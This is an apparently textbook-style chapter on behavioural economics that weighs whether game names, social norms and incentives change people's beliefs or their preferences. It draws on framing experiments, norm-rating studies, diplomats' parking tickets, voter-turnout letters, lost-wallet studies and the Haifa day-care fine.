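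When two players like her meet, neither gains by switching alone, whether both are cooperating or both are defecting. Both would rather cooperate, but each needs to be confident that the other will. The game's name can give them that confidence if both associate it with cooperation. Economists call anything that does this a coordination device.

A change in expectations can't make everyone cooperate. Someone with β below 0.4 will defect even if they are certain that the other player will cooperate, because the guilt of being 5 ahead reduces their utility by less than the 2 they gain.

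The name might instead change the utility function. Suppose the word "Community" makes cooperating feel better, adding 1 to our player's utility when she cooperates. She now cooperates whenever p is at least 0.6. If she thinks the other player has a 70% chance of cooperating under either name, she will defect in the Wall Street Game and cooperate in the Community Game. Her choices are the same as before, so we can't tell from them whether the name changed her expectations or her preferences.

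Asking players what they expected helps only a little. The Israeli trainees' moves were related to what they expected of the other player, as they would be if expectations influenced moves. But people who have decided to cooperate for some other reason may assume that others will do the same, which psychologists call the false consensus effect.

### Removing the need to guess

A better test is to change the game so that players don't have to guess what the others will do. If the game's name affects their choices only through those expectations, it should then have no effect.

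Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) found in *Social framing effects* that people cooperated more in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma when it was called the Community Game than when it was called the Stock Market Game. The difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled their own action, and also when the players moved one after the other, so the second player knew what the first had done. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that names affect people's beliefs rather than their preferences.

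In the example, a second mover who sees the first player cooperate gets 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so she cooperates. If the first player defects, she gets −3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she defects. Her expectations don't affect either choice. The first player still has to guess how the second will respond, but if the name doesn't affect second movers, there is no obvious reason for it to affect this guess.

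Even a name that made cooperating worth 1 more wouldn't change this second mover's choices. The test works because some other people are closer to being indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Someone with β = 0.3 gets 3.5 from defecting against a cooperator and 3 from cooperating, so an extra 1 would make him cooperate. If the Community name had made cooperation much more attractive in itself, some people like him should have switched to cooperating.

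Dictator games are a similar test, since the recipient makes no decision for the dictator to predict. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2013) varied the game's name in three large experiments and found no significant effect on giving. This is good evidence against the idea that the word "community" simply makes people more generous.

Goerg and colleagues compared the two kinds of game with a different change of wording. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players each had 100 Talers, an experimental currency. Some players chose how much to transfer to the other player, who received double that amount. Others chose how much to transfer from the other player to themselves, and whatever they left was doubled for the other player. The instructions avoided the words "give" and "take", and both versions allowed the same combinations of payoffs.

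The 106 players cooperated more than twice as much in the giving version. They also expected more cooperation from the other player, and thought the other player expected more from them. In a dictator game with the same two descriptions, the 96 dictators' transfers didn't differ significantly, and neither did their beliefs about what recipients expected. Goerg and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't show that expectations caused the difference in the prisoner's dilemma, since the players stated their beliefs after deciding.

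The null result for dictators is also somewhat uncertain. The estimated effect was about a tenth as large as in the prisoner's dilemma, but its standard error was more than twice the estimate. In Flage's much larger pool of experiments, dictators were somewhat more generous when taking than when giving.

That effect strengthens the case for expectations. If people dislike taking, and nothing else changes, they should cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting means taking, but Goerg and colleagues' players cooperated much less. The most natural explanation is that they expected others to take money from them, although a dislike of being exploited may also have mattered more in that version.

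Expectations of this kind may depend on where people live. In an earlier experiment with the same sort of game, Walkowitz and Goerg (*The Janus Face of Cooperation*, 2007) found that Palestinians cooperated substantially more in the giving version, while Israelis cooperated about equally in both. A description can coordinate people only if they interpret it the same way, so differences between groups are not surprising.

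### Measuring preferences and beliefs together

Bernold and colleagues tried to measure both possible causes in the same people. Their 188 participants in Zürich took part in an experiment called either the "Community Game", the "Wall Street Game", the "Environment Game" or the "Game". The name appeared throughout the instructions, and participants had to enter it on the computer before they began.

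Each participant first made 15 decisions about dividing money with a stranger, from which the researchers calculated how much weight the participant gave to the other person's payoff. These weights were about the same in the Community and Wall Street groups, which agrees with the dictator experiments.

Participants then played a public goods game in groups of four. Each had 20 points, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 before dividing them equally. A player got back only 0.4 points for each point contributed, but if everyone contributed everything, each would finish with 32 points instead of 20. In a single round, the average contribution was between 52% and 59% of the points under every name, and people's expectations of what others would contribute hardly varied either. Judging by this round alone, the name had no effect on preferences, beliefs or behaviour.

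A difference appeared only when participants played ten rounds, joining a new group each time and learning the results after every round.

| Name | Average contribution, first round | Average contribution, all ten rounds | Average expected contribution, all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 11.8 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| Environment | 11.0 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Game | 10.4 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Wall Street | 10.5 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

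Most of the difference came from people whose earlier decisions had shown concern for others. In the Community Game, these people contributed 76% of their points in the first round and 67% in the last. In the Wall Street Game, they contributed 49% in the first round and 28.5% in the last. More selfish participants reduced their contributions over time whatever the game was called.

Bernold and colleagues suggest that the Community name encouraged people to act on their existing concern for others, while the Wall Street name led them to set it aside. On this account, the name changed more than people's beliefs, but it didn't change their preferences as measured by the earlier decisions. If they are right, we can't infer from someone's decisions about dividing money what they will do in another game, even under the same name. This is a problem for attempts to predict behaviour from one measured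 utility function.

Some of the gap, though, may just reflect which people happened to be in which session. There were only two sessions for each name, and the new groups in each round came from the same session. People in these games tend to match what they see others contribute, so if a few participants in one session start out generous, others will come to expect generosity and respond to it, and small differences will grow. The beliefs in the table are therefore partly a result of earlier contributions and can't be treated simply as a cause of contributions.

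*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), a working paper from the CESifo research network, describes a repeated game in which players contributed one after another. Average contributions were significantly higher under the Wall Street name than under the Community name, which is hard to square with the idea that some names simply make people kinder. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them.

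Such a reversal is possible if names work through expectations, because a name can mean different things to different groups. But the statistical control is weaker evidence than Ellingsen and colleagues' experiments. In a repeated game, people's expectations follow from what has already happened, so controlling for expectations can remove a difference that began with preferences. The name also mattered even though players took turns, perhaps because the game was repeated and a player who had just seen someone else's move still had to guess what would happen in later rounds.

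### Does taking turns change the rules?

Ellingsen and colleagues' conclusion depends on the assumption that players bring the same preferences to a game whether they move at the same time or in turn, which may be false. People who must choose without knowing the other player's move may think it right to share equally, but people who already know that move may think it right to match it. These are different social norms, meaning shared views about which action is appropriate, and the order of moves could determine which one people have in mind.

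A German online experiment with 1,088 participants provides evidence for this. Each had €10 and could transfer any part of it to another participant, who received double that amount. Participants first said what they expected the other person to transfer and chose their own transfer. They then listed in advance how they would respond to each possible transfer from the other person, a procedure experimenters call the strategy method.

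If both methods measured the same preferences, someone who expected to receive €3 should have transferred the amount they listed as their response to €3. People transferred €5.94 on average, but their lists and expectations implied €4.72. Among people whose lists showed they would give more if others did, the gap came from those who expected €5 or less. They gave more than their lists implied, often half of their money.

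The researchers then asked other people to rate how appropriate each transfer was, and paid those who gave the most common rating. Raters considered it most appropriate to give half when the person making the transfer didn't know what the other had done, but to give the same amount as the other when that person did know. So the method of asking changed the norm as well as removing the need to guess.

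Something similar could have happened in Ellingsen and colleagues' sequential game. If seeing the other player's move made people think mainly about matching it, a name that affected their preferences in the ordinary game might have had no effect here. The same problem applies to Bernold and colleagues' lists of conditional contributions. Those lists showed no sign that the Community name made people more cooperative, and people in the Wall Street Game listed slightly higher contributions than people in the Community Game.

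This objection is weaker against the version where only one player controlled their action, and it doesn't apply to dictator games, because neither involves responding to the other player's choice. The word "community" may have little meaning when only one person acts, since it suggests people doing something together. But then the name would change preferences only in games where expectations also matter, and expectations already explain the result there without assuming that preferences change.

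### Stronger words

Expectations are a less convincing explanation when the wording describes a particular action instead of the whole game. Valerio Capraro and Andrea Vanzo (2019) had dictators decide whether they or the recipient would get 50 cents, so there was no other player's move to predict. As Goerg and colleagues report, people were more generous when the instructions described the decision as stealing or taking than when they described it as giving or donating. Most people can ignore a title at the top of an instruction sheet more easily than a statement that keeping the money is stealing.

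*Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024), a review of research on language in economic games, collects several results like this and argues that words also affect choices through emotions and norms. In one experiment, people chose between an equal division of money and one with a larger total. They usually preferred whichever option the experimenters had labelled the "nice thing to do". In another, recipients in a dictator game could choose the wording the dictator would see, and they tended to pick words likely to earn them more.

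The review also describes an ultimatum game in which Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues (2017) gave the responder's refusal two names. Responders were more willing to turn down a low offer when this was called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was called "reducing the proposer's payoff". Refusing had the same effect on the money under either name, and the responder had already seen the offer, so the difference can't have come from a change in what responders expected the proposer to do.

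## Social norms and behaviour outside the laboratory

Some people keep less money when the instructions describe this as stealing, perhaps because the word changes which action seems appropriate. If so, a person might still have a stable utility function, with fixed weights on money and on behaving appropriately, and the context would determine only what counts as appropriate. Economists have tested this idea by measuring norms in the laboratory. Data on parking tickets, elections and lost wallets provide evidence on how people behave when they don't know they are being studied.

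### Norms, habits, values and fears

Social norms are a group's shared views of which actions are appropriate. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) take two features of norms from the social theorist Jon Elster. First, norms apply to actions, not outcomes, so different norms can apply to giving someone $5 and to leaving alone the $5 they already have. Second, members of the group must jointly recognise the norm and expect each other to know about it.

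A traveller who joins the back of a queue in a foreign airport, among people she will never see again, is probably following a social norm, because she and everyone else there know that pushing in is wrong. By contrast, a commuter who takes the same seat every morning is acting out of habit, since nobody thinks she ought to sit there. Someone who refuses meat at a table of meat-eaters is acting on a personal value, and a driver who slows down only for speed cameras is afraid of a fine.

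These motives overlap because people often punish those who break norms, and many personally agree with the norms they follow. Researchers can separate the effect of a norm from fear of punishment by removing the punishment and seeing what people do. Separating it from the effect of personal values is harder because it requires evidence about what the rest of the group thinks.

What people usually do can also differ from what they think one should do. In the dictator game, most dictators keep more than half of the money, but people asked to judge the game largely agree that an equal split is the most appropriate choice.

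### Paying people to agree on what is appropriate

Krupka and Weber write a person's utility from an action a as

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a).

Here π(a) is the money the person gets from the action and V is the value they place on it. N(a) is how appropriate the group considers the action, from −1 to 1, and γ is how much the person cares about its appropriateness. Someone with γ = 0 always chooses the action that pays the most.

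If economists inferred this function's N from people's choices, they could attribute any increase in giving to a stronger norm. Krupka and Weber therefore measured N separately. They asked 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan, none of whom played the dictator game, to read about it and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Participants earned an extra $5 or $10 if their rating of one randomly selected action matched the most common rating in their session, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others would say, whatever their own opinion.

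Some participants rated a standard game, in which the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. Others rated a "bully" game, in which both players start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The possible final payoffs are the same in both games.

| Dictator ends with | Recipient ends with | Average rating, standard game | Average rating, bully game |
|---|---|---|---|
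| $10 | $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 | $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 | $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 | $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 | $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 | $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters judged taking some of the recipient's money to be clearly worse than giving too little, but taking all of it to be only slightly worse than giving nothing. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more dictators would split the money equally in the bully game, and that a larger share of the rest would take everything.

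Krupka and Weber then had 106 other students play one game or the other for real money. Leaving out the few who gave away more than half, 37% split the money equally in the bully game and 17% in the standard game. Among those who kept more than half, 16 of 31 left the recipient nothing in the bully game, compared with 16 of 40 in the standard game. They report that this second difference is also statistically significant once they control for class size, but with so few people, the difference without that control could easily be due to chance.

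From these choices, they estimated a weight of 0.656 on each dollar and a γ of 1.858. For someone with these weights, keeping $10 in the standard game has a utility of 0.656 × 10 − 1.858 × 0.80, or about 5.07. Splitting equally has a utility of 0.656 × 5 + 1.858 × 0.87, or about 4.90, so this person keeps everything. The ratings are different in the bully game, so the same weights give 4.89 for taking everything and 5.01 for an equal split, and the same person splits equally.

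### Whether the weights carry over to other games

Moving from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one raises N by 2. At the estimated weights, this is worth 2 × 1.858 ÷ 0.656, or about $5.66. If people have a stable concern for norms, this amount should be similar in other games.

Krupka and Weber's participants also rated the actions in earlier experiments. In one by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, dictators could leave with the full $10 without the recipient ever hearing about the game. With this option, the average gift fell by about half. Raters scored leaving with $10 at −0.07 and staying and keeping $10 at −0.82, although the payoffs are the same. The estimated value of complying with the norm was $5.68, almost exactly the same as before.

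The ratings also help explain why dictators gave less when List let them take a dollar. Raters scored giving nothing at −0.75 in his original game but only −0.26 when the dictator could have taken money. However, the estimated value of complying was only $2.67. Krupka and Weber emphasise that neither the weight on money nor the weight on norms differed significantly from those in the other experiments. But the difference between $5.66 and $2.67 is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

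List's dictators divided $5, while those in the other experiments divided $10, so people were willing to give up a little over half of the money at stake in each case. This suggests that norms matter more in dollar terms when more money is at stake, which a fixed γ and a fixed weight on each dollar can't explain. When Krupka and Weber used the weights from their own $10 game to predict choices in List's game, they correctly predicted the direction of the change but predicted more fairness than List observed.

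Raters probably weren't guessing what other people would do, because they rated an equal split highest and few dictators in the standard game choose one. The ratings also don't seem to depend on the rater's role in the game. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) got similar ratings from dictators, recipients and people with no stake. In another experiment that Krupka and Weber describe, foreign-born students gave different answers when they had to match American students than when they had to match people from their home country. This is good evidence that the method measures a group's view and not just the rater's own values.

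### A moral cost that depends on who is watching

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, had earlier proposed a similar function with more variables:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

W is the action a's effect on the person's wealth, and this effect depends on the stakes v. M is the action's moral cost or benefit. The moral cost rises with the harm the action does to others, the strength of the norm n against it, and the scrutiny s the person is under. A visitor may tip in a restaurant she'll never return to because not tipping has a moral cost, and she is even more likely to tip if she is there with a client.

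Levitt and List used the model to argue that laboratory experiments exaggerate generosity, because participants know that a researcher is recording what they do. Krupka and Weber are more optimistic, and think that people may share in one dictator game but not another for the same reason that they tip at a coffee shop but not at a fast-food restaurant. If so, small changes in a situation affect behaviour in ordinary life as they do in dictator games.

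Levitt and List's model is harder to refute because they did not measure M, which can change for many reasons. Higher stakes make a selfish action more tempting, but they can also make it more shameful, as when people forgive shoplifting more readily than embezzling millions. Generosity could therefore rise or fall with the stakes, although Levitt and List expect it will usually fall. Krupka and Weber's function makes firmer predictions but has no separate term for scrutiny. If people behave better when others are watching, either N or γ has to change.

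### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity prevented New York City from making United Nations diplomats pay parking fines. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) used the city's records to examine how diplomats from 149 countries parked when they didn't have to pay the fines. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines of over $18 million. In October 2002, the State Department allowed the city to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets.

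| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Diplomats from countries that experts and investors considered corrupt tended to have more unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel estimated that a country with Norway's corruption score would have about 80% fewer than one with Nigeria's. There were many exceptions, and the simple correlation between corruption and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18. Kuwait was less corrupt than average but had many unpaid tickets, and Colombia had none despite being more corrupt than average.

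The relationship remained when Fisman and Miguel controlled for national income, which might have mattered because diplomats from richer countries could afford more parking spaces. It also held for tickets issued late at night and more than five blocks from the United Nations, which probably had little to do with work.

Narrow self-interest easily explains why unpaid tickets fell by about 98% once the city could remove diplomats' license plates, but not why Norwegian and Canadian diplomats had none even when they had the same immunity as everyone else. Fisman and Miguel found little sign that these diplomats were worried about their reputations at home. A search of 504 European news outlets turned up only 25 stories on the subject, mostly about the problem in general. Diplomats who ran up tickets early in their stay didn't leave New York any sooner, as they might have if their governments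 had punished them.

The best explanation for the differences between countries is that diplomats brought norms with them from home. In terms of Krupka and Weber's function, diplomats from different countries may have disagreed about how wrong it is to park illegally, or they may have agreed but cared to different degrees, and we can't tell which from the tickets alone.

Diplomats also left more tickets unpaid the longer they stayed. Fisman and Miguel report an increase of 8.4% a month. However, their regression uses the logarithm of time, which would mean that doubling a stay raised the number by only about 6%. The proportional increase was largest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who started with very few tickets. Perhaps they arrived with a norm against illegal parking and gradually learnt that nobody in New York would enforce it. But this difference between countries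 was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with their own earlier record.

*Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020) reports a related pattern among New York taxi drivers. Drivers whose predicted home countries were more corrupt took longer detours on trips from LaGuardia airport, where a longer route raises the fare. A gap in corruption like that between Nicaragua and Germany was associated with a detour about 0.2 miles longer, which is nearly half of the average detour. The relationship did not appear on trips from JFK airport, where the fare is fixed. So even if these drivers had a weaker norm against cheating, it seems to have affected their routes only when a longer route raised the fare.

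### Telling the neighbours who voted

A single vote almost never decides an election, so someone with purely selfish preferences has little reason to spend time voting. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, tested how much people's sense of duty and concern for their reputation affect turnout. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary election, they randomly assigned 180,002 households to receive one of four letters or no letter.

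Every letter urged people to do their civic duty and vote. One version added nothing. Another told recipients that researchers would check the public records to see whether they had voted. A third listed which members of the household had voted in earlier elections and promised an updated list after the coming one. The last also listed the neighbours' voting records and said the neighbours would receive the same information.

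| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% |
| Researchers will check | 32.2% |
| Household will see | 34.5% |
| Neighbours will see | 37.8% |

Reputation best explains the differences between letters. The letter about civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points, while the letter that also involved the neighbours raised it by 8.1. Nobody offered voters money or threatened them with a fine. The experiment doesn't show that duty is unimportant, because the 1.8 points measure only the effect of a reminder, and many of the people who received no letter may have voted because they already felt they should.

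The threat of exposure also depends on a norm, because people wouldn't mind their neighbours knowing they had stayed at home if nobody thought it was wrong.

These results are difficult to explain with a fixed γ and a norm about voting. Failing to vote is presumably just as inappropriate when nobody finds out. If N is the same for every letter, the letter about the neighbours must have raised γ, which means γ depends on context. One could instead keep γ fixed and add a separate term for reputation, as Levitt and List do with scrutiny. That seems more natural, but then a concern for norms can't explain the results by itself.

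### Wallets with more money in them

Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant gave each wallet to an employee at a place such as a museum or post office, said somebody must have lost it, and left. The transparent wallets held business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45, and others had no money.

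Employees reported 51% of the wallets with money and 40% of those without, according to Scientific American. Money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries, The Economist notes, although people generally expect the opposite. In three countries, the researchers also tried wallets with about $94. Employees reported 72% of these, around ten percentage points more than wallets with the smaller sum.

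Someone who cared only about their own money would keep the cash, and would have more reason to keep a larger amount. The presence of security cameras or other people made no difference to the reporting rate, which suggests that employees were not protecting their reputations out of fear of being caught. They were not completely anonymous, however, because the research assistant had seen their faces and might have come back.

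Cohn and colleagues thought employees had two motives for reporting a lost wallet. They cared about the owner, since they were more likely to report a wallet that also contained a key, which is useless to anyone else. They also didn't want to feel like thieves. In surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, people said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. This fits an internal norm, but it fits a personal value equally well, because the researchers did not separately measure what people thought others would consider appropriate.

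Critics have questioned what the experiment measured. A wallet counted as reported only if an employee emailed the owner, so someone who put it in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back would count as dishonest. When Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and went back for the wallets, they recovered far more than employees had reported by email. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* (2025) makes a similar case for considering what people in a particular place think one should do. In defence of the measure, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues (2022) found that reporting rates help to predict countries' economic development and government effectiveness, after accounting for existing measures of trust and similar qualities.

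This objection applies mainly to comparisons between countries. It is a weaker explanation for the effect of money within a country, because employees who received empty wallets could also have kept them in a drawer. Employees may have thought that returning a wallet with cash was more urgent, but that motive wouldn't be selfish.

The result may not apply to other situations, such as finding a wallet on the street. An employee who accepts lost property at work may feel responsible for it in a way that a passer-by does not. *To Steal or Not to Steal* cites a review that found 14 field experiments on stealing and dishonesty over natural sums of money. In most of them, people behaved worse when they had more to gain. Levitt and List's model allows for both patterns, since the moral cost of keeping the money may rise faster or more slowly than its value. But they had expected financial gain to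 outweigh the moral cost as the stakes rose, which did not happen with the wallets.

### Could concern for norms be a stable trait?

If γ, the weight a person puts on following norms, is a stable trait and only the norm depends on context, researchers should be able to measure the norm in advance and use one γ to predict a person's behaviour in several situations. People who give up a lot of money to follow a norm in one situation should also do so in others. The theory would be wrong if people's behaviour changed when the measured norm had not, or if each person needed a different γ for every situation.

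Krupka and Weber's results show that groups of people in similar games put similar weights on norms, but because each person made choices in only one game, they don't show that any individual's weight stays similar across games. The average weight, γ, would be the same in two games even if half of the people cared a lot about norms only in the first and the other half only in the second.

The wallet results suggest that the weights people put on norms in dictator games don't carry over well to other settings. In Krupka and Weber's experiments, moving from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one was worth about $5. Someone with those weights would keep a wallet containing $94, however strong the norm against it, because the norm rating N cannot go below −1. But most employees reported the wallet. They were different people in a different setting, and keeping someone's wallet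 may be far worse than giving little in a dictator game, even if raters would call both "very socially inappropriate". To defend a stable norm weight γ, researchers would need a scale that can compare norms across situations, and they would need to set it before looking at how people behave.

Some evidence comes from individuals in the German experiment where participants chose one transfer and then listed their responses to every transfer they might receive. Raters thought different norms applied to the two methods. Participants who tended to match the other person's transfer gave about €1.24 less under the second. The 57 people who listed zero in every case gave almost nothing under either method, as they should if their γ is close to zero. But they made both decisions minutes apart in the same game.

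Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016) compared more varied tasks. They had participants walk a figure across a screen past a series of red traffic lights, and told them that the rule was to wait for green. Participants lost money for every second they waited and faced no penalty for walking on. Those who waited longer also tended to give more in a dictator game, although waiting at the lights had not helped anyone. This is consistent with some people caring more than others about following rules of any kind. It could also mean that they were keener to do what they thought the experimenter wanted, which would affect both laboratory tasks but not how people park or whether they return a lost wallet.

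## When a fine or a payment has the opposite effect

A fine for something people already consider wrong gives them another reason not to do it. In Krupka and Weber's function, the fine lowers the payoff from the action but does not change how appropriate it is. A person with fixed weights on money and norms may therefore do it less often, but never more. Likewise, paying people for a good deed should not make them less willing to do it.

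In some well-known cases, fines seem to have increased the behavior they were meant to discourage, and payments to have reduced the behavior they were meant to encourage. The usual explanation is crowding out, in which a fine or payment weakens a moral or social motive. The incentive has the opposite effect if it weakens that motive by more than the money adds.

### Late parents in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The contract stated the closing time but no penalty for lateness.

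For four weeks, the researchers only recorded how many parents came late. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time. The owner added the fines to the monthly bill, and the teachers who stayed behind got none of the money. At the start of the seventeenth week, the centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept recording for another four weeks. The other four centres never had a fine.

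| Average late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fined centres | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the fined centres and fell slightly in the others. Compared with before the fine, and relative to the control centres, the fined centres had about 9.2 more late pickups a week while the fine was in place and 12.5 more after it was removed.

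The sample was only ten centres, but while the fine was in force, weekly late pickups rose by more than 5 in every fined centre and by less than 1 in every control centre. If the fine had no effect, the chance that the six centres randomly chosen for it would also have the six largest increases is 1 in 210. The study began with twelve centres, but Gneezy and Rustichini left out two that had incomplete records.

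Most parents still came on time. With about 34 children per centre and a five-day week, 8 late pickups a week are roughly one in twenty of all pickups, and 16.4 are roughly one in ten.

The comparison between the first four weeks and the last four is the most informative about whether preferences are stable. There was no fine in either period, and the contract was the same. Yet parents at the centres that had introduced the fine came late more than twice as often in the last four weeks as in the first four. If parents cared only about their own time and money, something must have changed their beliefs about the consequences of being late.

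### What the fine may have changed

Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they came late too often. In the model, some owners are severe and willing to expel a child, while others are mild and would at most charge a fine. Parents can't tell which type theirs is, so they limit their lateness to what either type would tolerate.

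Suppose that going beyond this limit is worth 20 shekels to a parent, and that losing the child's place would be as bad as losing 1,000. If there is an even chance that the owner is severe, going beyond the limit has an expected cost of at least 500 shekels, so the parent doesn't risk it. In the model, a severe owner would expel the child rather than impose a fine, so parents can infer from the notice of the fine that their owner is mild. Coming late is worth 20 shekels to them and now costs only the 10-shekel fine, so they come late. After the owner cancels the fine, parents still know that she is mild, so they keep coming late.

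Their other explanation is that the fine changed which social norm applied. Parents may have seen a teacher who waited with their child as doing them a favour, which they should not exploit. Once there was a fine, they may have seen the extra time as a service with a price, which they could buy as often as they liked. Suppose a parent values coming late at 20 shekels but feels guilt worth 25 shekels about imposing on the teacher. She comes on time. If a 10-shekel fine removes the guilt, coming late is worth 20 − 10 = 10 shekels to her, so she comes late.

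Both explanations are compatible with a stable utility function. If parents learned that the owner was lenient, the function can depend only on their own time and money, and only their beliefs have changed. If the norm changed, the function must include how appropriate it is to come late, and the fine must have changed that. Gneezy and Rustichini did not measure beliefs or norms, and concluded that they could not rule out either explanation.

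The information explanation fits the timing somewhat better. In the first week of the fine, the fined centres averaged 6.5 late pickups, no more than before. Over the next three weeks the average rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2. Lateness would rise this way if parents gradually tested how the owner would react. If the notice had immediately led parents to see a favour as a purchase, lateness should have jumped in the first week, although a new norm might also take time to spread.

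Information would also have a lasting effect, since parents wouldn't forget what they had learned about the owner. The norm explanation implies that the guilt should return once the fine is removed. To account for the last four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

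Gneezy and Rustichini support the norm explanation with a different experiment. Participants received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and some were also promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer. Those promised the extra money did worse than those who were not, even though they had no day-care owner to test and no hidden penalty to worry about.

Another possible explanation is that a teacher who is already waiting with one child loses little by waiting with two. Once some parents start coming late, others who care about the teacher have less reason to hurry, even after the fine is removed. This explanation requires neither a mild owner nor a new norm.

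A better test would introduce a small fine at centres where parents already know they face no harsher penalty for being late. If the Haifa fine increased lateness only by showing parents that the owner was lenient, a fine at these centres should reduce lateness. If it did so by turning a favour into a purchase, lateness should rise at these centres too.

### Doubts about the records

In his *Discussion of “Behavioral Economics”* (2006), the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found it hard to believe that the experiment had gone as described, since Israel is a country "where rules are rarely enforced". According to passages quoted in the blog post *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, he found that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy, and he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. He also criticised behavioural economists for publicising a surprising result without scrutinising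 it.

Careless records alone would not produce this result, because the errors should have been similar in all ten centres. A more serious possibility is that staff recorded lateness more carefully once there was money to collect. But Gneezy and Rustichini say that writing down the names of late parents was already common practice. Better recording for billing also wouldn't explain why the number of late parents stayed high after the fine ended.

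Gneezy and Rustichini then repeated the experiment and described the results in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), a short unpublished report. They again used six centres with a 10-shekel fine and four without, this time over 18 weeks, and recorded each family's lateness. They also got the managers' permission for Rubinstein to call and ask about the study. One of the researchers interviewed some parents, who said that the centres did collect the fines.

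Lateness rose again in the fined centres but not in the others. It rose further when the fine ended, and this time that second increase was statistically significant. So the fine may have worked as an ordinary price in one respect, because parents came late more often once lateness was free.

The increase was largest among families who had already been late most often. If the fine had mainly relieved the guilt of conscientious parents, we might expect the largest change among families who had rarely been late. The second study makes it much less likely that the original result was a fluke or a clerical error. But the same researchers ran both studies, and they did not publish the fuller analysis they promised in the report.

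Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) found the opposite result in *Is a fine still a price?*, which turned the day-care study into a written scenario. They randomly assigned people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to one of two fines or an appeal to social norms, and asked how they would behave. The fines reduced anticipated lateness, which returned to its original level when the fines ended. A second scenario, about reporting income for tax, gave similar results.

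Metcalf and colleagues also asked participants about their reasons. The fines did not make participants worry less about what was right, or change their concerns about unstated penalties in the way Gneezy and Rustichini's model implies. This is evidence against both explanations, at least for people who read about a fine and answer straight away.

The field studies are better evidence than surveys of what parents do. People filling in a survey don't have to sit in traffic or face a teacher, and may simply assume that fines work. A survey also can't easily reproduce several weeks of seeing how the owner reacts. In Haifa, lateness did not rise in the first week of the fine, so a researcher who measured only the immediate response would have missed the effect too.

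But the surveys do show that people don't expect to react this way themselves, and nobody knows how often the result would occur elsewhere. Gneezy and Rustichini never suggested that all fines have this effect. They mention that many American day-care centres announce large late fees at the start of the year, and that few parents there seem to come late.

### Money for accepting nuclear waste

A payment can also seem to reduce people's willingness to make a sacrifice for others. In 1997, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported that Swiss residents were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site when offered money. In one survey of 305 residents, acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% when the question included a payment, and in another of 206, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the payment made no difference, according to the blog post *Crowding-out* (2013).

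Someone who cares only about their own payoff should prefer a waste site with a payment to the same site without one. The crowding-out explanation is that people were willing to accept the site as a civic duty, but the offer of money made the decision seem like a sale. A resident may feel obliged to do her share for the country but not to sell.

As in Haifa, the money could instead have changed people's beliefs. Residents might reasonably suspect that nobody would offer a large payment for accepting something harmless. A larger offer might then be more alarming, but it would also be worth more. These two effects could cancel out, so raising the offer would not necessarily reduce acceptance further.

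The residents were also answering a survey, and some may have refused because they hoped for a better offer. That would be a sensible bargaining tactic for someone who cared only about money.

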